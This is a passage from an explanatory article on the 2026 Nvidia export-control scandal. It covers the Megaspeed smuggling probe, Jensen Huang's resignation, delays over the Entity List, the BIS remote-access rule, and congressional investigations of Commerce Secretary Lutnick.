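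This explanation doesn't account for everything. Singaporean officials, who had joined the June inspection, later said they received "limited information or assistance" from the United States. If someone did restrict contact with Nvidia in August, a request from prosecutors in late 2025 can't be the reason. The lack of charges a year later is weak evidence of a cover-up, since smuggling cases usually take years.

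### Jensen Huang's resignation

On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing on 18 November. They were John Moolenaar of the China committee, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence. They gave him until 11 November to reply and wrote that Congress had to determine how far national security had been "placed at risk".

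The New York Times reported on 8 November that senior officials had received a highly classified memo before Trump's trip to China in May 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio oversaw the drafting of the memo, which reportedly warned that Huang was in a close relationship with a Chinese spy. News reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive. The newspaper's sources said US officials had concluded that she worked for China's Ministry of State Security. The government has not released the memo, and prosecutors have not publicly charged her.

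The relationship matters to the security inquiry because she ran a company that bought restricted technology from Jensen Huang's, and he had unusual access to the President and advised him on the rules governing those sales. No public evidence shows that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. Trump said on 9 November, "I haven't heard he's done anything wrong" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). Trump also said the FBI was "looking into" the matter, which neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed.

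Huang resigned on 12 November. The Trump administration then pushed for his return, and YouGov and Rasmussen Reports both polled the public about it. He was Nvidia's chief executive again by the time he testified to the Senate on 3 December.

It is unclear when Trump learned of the officials' suspicions. Unnamed sources told the New York Times that someone briefed him in October 2025. Others said Rubio raised the subject in May 2026, when Trump's plane stopped in Alaska to refuel and Rubio learned that Huang was joining the trip. Asked about the May trip, Trump said he "didn't hear about it then". If the October report is right, he allowed H200 sales about two months after learning that officials suspected the woman was a spy. That would be a reason to question how much weight he gave Huang's advice, but it would not change what the H200 can do for China.

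### Who kept Megaspeed off the Entity List

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the dispute inside the administration public on 13 November. He said Treasury, State and Defense had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). In the Reuters account, he also named the US Trade Representative's office as favouring the listing (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*). Asked why Commerce had not acted, Bessent told his questioners to ask the department about its "internal processes" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

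Commerce does not make these decisions alone, because a majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company. Treasury votes only in some cases, and the Trade Representative has no seat. If Treasury had a vote on Megaspeed, the three departments Bessent named (Treasury, State and Defense) held a majority of the five votes. If it didn't, State and Defense also needed Energy's vote for a majority of the four.

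The committee must vote on a proposed name within 30 days unless all members agree to wait, so a delay of months has only a few possible causes. Perhaps nobody formally proposed Megaspeed, or all the members agreed to postpone the vote. In either case, the departments that wanted the listing share the blame. The other possibility is that the committee approved the listing and Commerce didn't publish it, as Bessent's remark about the pen suggests. Reuters had reported in June that Commerce was holding back additions the committee had already approved.

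Commerce may not have been protecting Megaspeed in particular, since it was also holding off on action against more than 100 other companies, reportedly for fear of upsetting Beijing. Bessent's criticism of that motive is awkward because he had himself described the H20 ban as something the administration used in talks with China. Trump partly supported Bessent on 16 November, saying of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

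Listing Megaspeed earlier would have done more than Nvidia's own "no sell" list, which did not bind server makers or resellers. Investigators evidently thought Megaspeed might be buying from those companies, because they had asked about indirect sales. But a listing would not have recovered chips that had already left Singapore.

By 23 November, ten days after Bessent's complaint, BIS had put Megaspeed and six other companies on the list. Ten days would hardly have been enough if the obstacle had been a shortage of analysts, so the earlier delay looks like a decision by the department's leaders, whatever their reason.

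### The remote access rule

On 16 November, BIS put on public display an interim final rule that would have affected a business like Megaspeed's. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore and restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but the chips are the same.

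By design, the rule limits sales of AI chips to data centres anywhere that serve companies from countries under an arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described limits on sales to data centres in those countries. The rule has no expiry date, although CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) called it temporary. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect before BIS has considered public comments. People can send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

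The dates also vary because BIS dated its press release 15 November, displayed the text of the rule on the 16th and published it in the Federal Register on the 19th, when it took effect. In the table, "Chinese companies" means companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

| Situation | Who needs a licence | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips going to a data centre that will rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies | Anyone who ships or transfers the chips knowing of that use | From 19 November 2026 |
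| A data centre that starts doing so after it has the chips | Its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer | From 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre that was already doing so before publication | The data centre, if it wants to continue | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Anyone who ships them there or transfers them within the country, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the sale | From 19 November 2026 |

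Some shipments already on their way when the rule came out have a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, two posts that Rubio holds.

The threshold for "a lot" is a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a TPP of 36,000 each. Data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 200 B200s at each of two sites. Each site has a TPP of 7.2 million, which is under the threshold, but if the sites are linked, they total 14.4 million and the operator's supplier needs a licence. The licence requirement also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

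BIS will judge these applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips can train other AI models and a data centre would have to know what its customer was doing with them.

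BIS told existing data centres that serve Chinese companies to get a licence within the 90 days or "face future export restrictions". It threatened to cut off new chips rather than impose an ordinary penalty, probably because the chips in those data centres are already abroad and BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster called the rule's assertions about earlier deployments significant but contestable. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would give BIS a firmer legal basis by letting it regulate the rental itself.

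The rule's less noticed third part applies to chip factories. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that certain advanced processors they make are data-centre AI chips, which need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. BIS wants to stop companies from countries of concern from designing a chip elsewhere and ordering it from a leading factory.

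The five-country requirement should make diversion easier to catch, because officials can now examine a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore before the chips leave. It will also send many more large orders to a licensing staff that had lost at least 15 officers by April. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, as they did under the suspended Affiliates Rule.

Getting that advice could be awkward, because BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, but the rule directs technical questions to a BIS division director. Kevin Kurland, one of the veterans who had left the bureau, was by then commenting on the rule for CSIS (Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*).

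### "Cases died inside Commerce"

On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that the trouble went well beyond Megaspeed and that dozens of Commerce investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official said, in a passage that Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) reproduces. The official added that the staff "were not empowered" to enforce the law fully.

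The account comes from insiders, at least some of whom have left the department and may resent its leaders. CBS published similar allegations in November, also from former Commerce officials, so the two reports may share sources and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

Some support comes from inside the government. A senior administration official told Caputo and Kight (2026), in *GOP "hunger" to remove Lutnick rises in the Senate*, that the FBI had tried to interview Kessler as a witness, not a target, and that Commerce had rebuffed its agents. The official said Kessler had finally given an interview in the weeks before the article. This source is also unnamed, and the administration was divided enough by then that officials elsewhere had reasons to blame Commerce.

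Commerce dismissed the claims as a "ridiculous accusation" and said it consistently worked with the Justice Department to conclude cases quickly. It also said Kessler had made export controls "stronger than ever". In their November statement, the two departments had counted 17 defendants charged with chip smuggling in six investigations under Trump, and BIS agents helped lead the largest, the Super Micro case. These cases show that Commerce wasn't blocking every chip investigation, but they don't rule out dozens of stalled ones. Neither side has published the number of inquiries BIS opened, closed or left idle in 2025.

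If the account is accurate, a staff shortage is a poor explanation. An understaffed office works through its cases slowly, but its agents would not need to persuade another agency to take them. These investigators apparently had evidence and wanted to pursue it, but couldn't get their superiors to agree. Export Enforcement was also gaining money and positions while Export Administration shrank.

The departures may still have made interference easier. Dan Clutch, the acting head of the Office of Export Enforcement, left BIS around the beginning of August 2025, the same month that Nvidia's lawyer reportedly contacted the Megaspeed investigators. An experienced career official can object in writing to an improper instruction and knows whom to tell outside the agency. A temporary successor, or one who owes the job to the people giving the instruction, is in a weaker position to do either. No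 published account shows that Clutch's absence affected a particular case, so this link is a guess.

Political interference can happen without corruption. Officials could have slowed a smuggling case because they believed it would upset trade talks with Beijing, just as they reportedly held back Entity List additions. Lutnick's critics suspect a worse motive. According to Caputo and Kight, lawmakers are concerned about accusations that his department's lax treatment of Nvidia helped his family's businesses and investments. Commerce says Lutnick has "fully complied" with his ethics agreement, and no public evidence shows that he stopped an investigation to make money for his family.

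### Congress demands answers

Soon after Huang resigned, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened their own inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). One question was whether the company's contacts with Commerce had influenced the Megaspeed investigation (Outlook India, *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*, 2026). Without a majority, Democrats can ask for documents but can't demand them until they take control of both chambers in January.

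On 3 December, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which Republicans still ran, and members of both parties questioned him harshly. He had declined its senior Democrat's invitation to testify in June. The same day, the committee voted unanimously to authorise a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not attend a public hearing on 17 December.

Lutnick had agreed to testify and then tried to back out, and the chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, threatened to compel him. He blamed the White House for the attempt, but a White House official told Caputo and Kight that this was untrue. Scott had rarely confronted the administration over chips before. That day he also cleared the way for three chip bills to go into the defence bill.

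Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also criticized Kessler, saying he had "outsourced" oversight of Nvidia's chips to the company itself. The charge is consistent with the reported instruction about contact with Nvidia and with the H200 rule, under which BIS relies on the seller's own sales figures to apply the volume cap.

Some Republicans were willing to go further. One senior Republican aide told Caputo and Kight that the House would probably impeach Lutnick, and an adviser to a Republican senator spoke of a "hunger to remove" him. The House can impeach by a simple majority, which Democrats will have in January, although no Democrat had publicly called for impeachment by early December. The Senate has never removed a Cabinet secretary, and doing so would take a two-thirds vote, including many Republicans.

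### Agreement on China or anger at Lutnick

Lawmakers in both parties called the alleged failures a threat to national security. Most of the parties' old agreement on China had survived until then, and Republicans and Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted almost unanimously for chip bills in January and March 2026. Republicans had been unwilling to challenge Trump's decisions, but by December some were more willing to do so.

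Lutnick's unpopularity explains part of the change. Caputo and Kight quote Republican senators and aides who called him "arrogant" and said they knew no senator who liked him. An adviser described him as a Wall Street billionaire who seemed to have helped his own children, the kind of person Trump's base dislikes. He was also safer to criticize than the President, because Republicans could question him without blaming Trump. Jim Banks had taken a similar approach in March, when he signed a tough letter with Elizabeth Warren that blamed Nvidia and the smugglers instead of Trump.

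The midterm defeat also mattered. Corruption was a top concern for voters, and one Republican chief of staff said anonymously of Trump's hold on senators, "The fear factor is gone." That was one aide's opinion a month after a bad election, when people tend to overstate such things. The timing of some Republican moves fits that view, since the three House chairmen wrote to Huang the day after the vote and Scott cleared the chip bills a month later. But the news about Huang came out in the same weeks, so the timing doesn't show how much was due to the election and how much to the scandal.

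Trump's weakness alone probably doesn't explain Republican anger at Lutnick, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth survived an impeachment vote in the Republican House in November. The anger seems to come from the combination of Nvidia, China and Lutnick's own standing in Congress, though the House and Senate may judge such cases differently.

The chip bills are better evidence about policy than the hearings. The main bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months but leave H200 sales legal under conditions. Trump had already excluded Blackwell chips from his December 2025 decision. So even during the scandal, Republican leaders were agreeing to write Trump's limits into law rather than reverse what he had allowed.

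From January, Democrats will decide which bills the House Foreign Affairs Committee takes up. They could bring forward Gregory Meeks's bill to ban H200 sales outright, which the Republican majority did not consider. A ban could pass the House with Democratic votes alone, but overriding a veto by Trump would require many Republicans to vote openly against his policy, and few have done so.

Their cooperation may not last. Democrats have promised investigations of Trump, his family and his administration, and Republicans who helped question Lutnick may defend the President over his family's cryptocurrency business or his talks with Xi. Frances Lee's research on how congressional leaders treat a president of the other party suggests that the parties would then begin to disagree about chips too. They would most likely split first over the H200, because it is the only sale that Trump personally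 announced.
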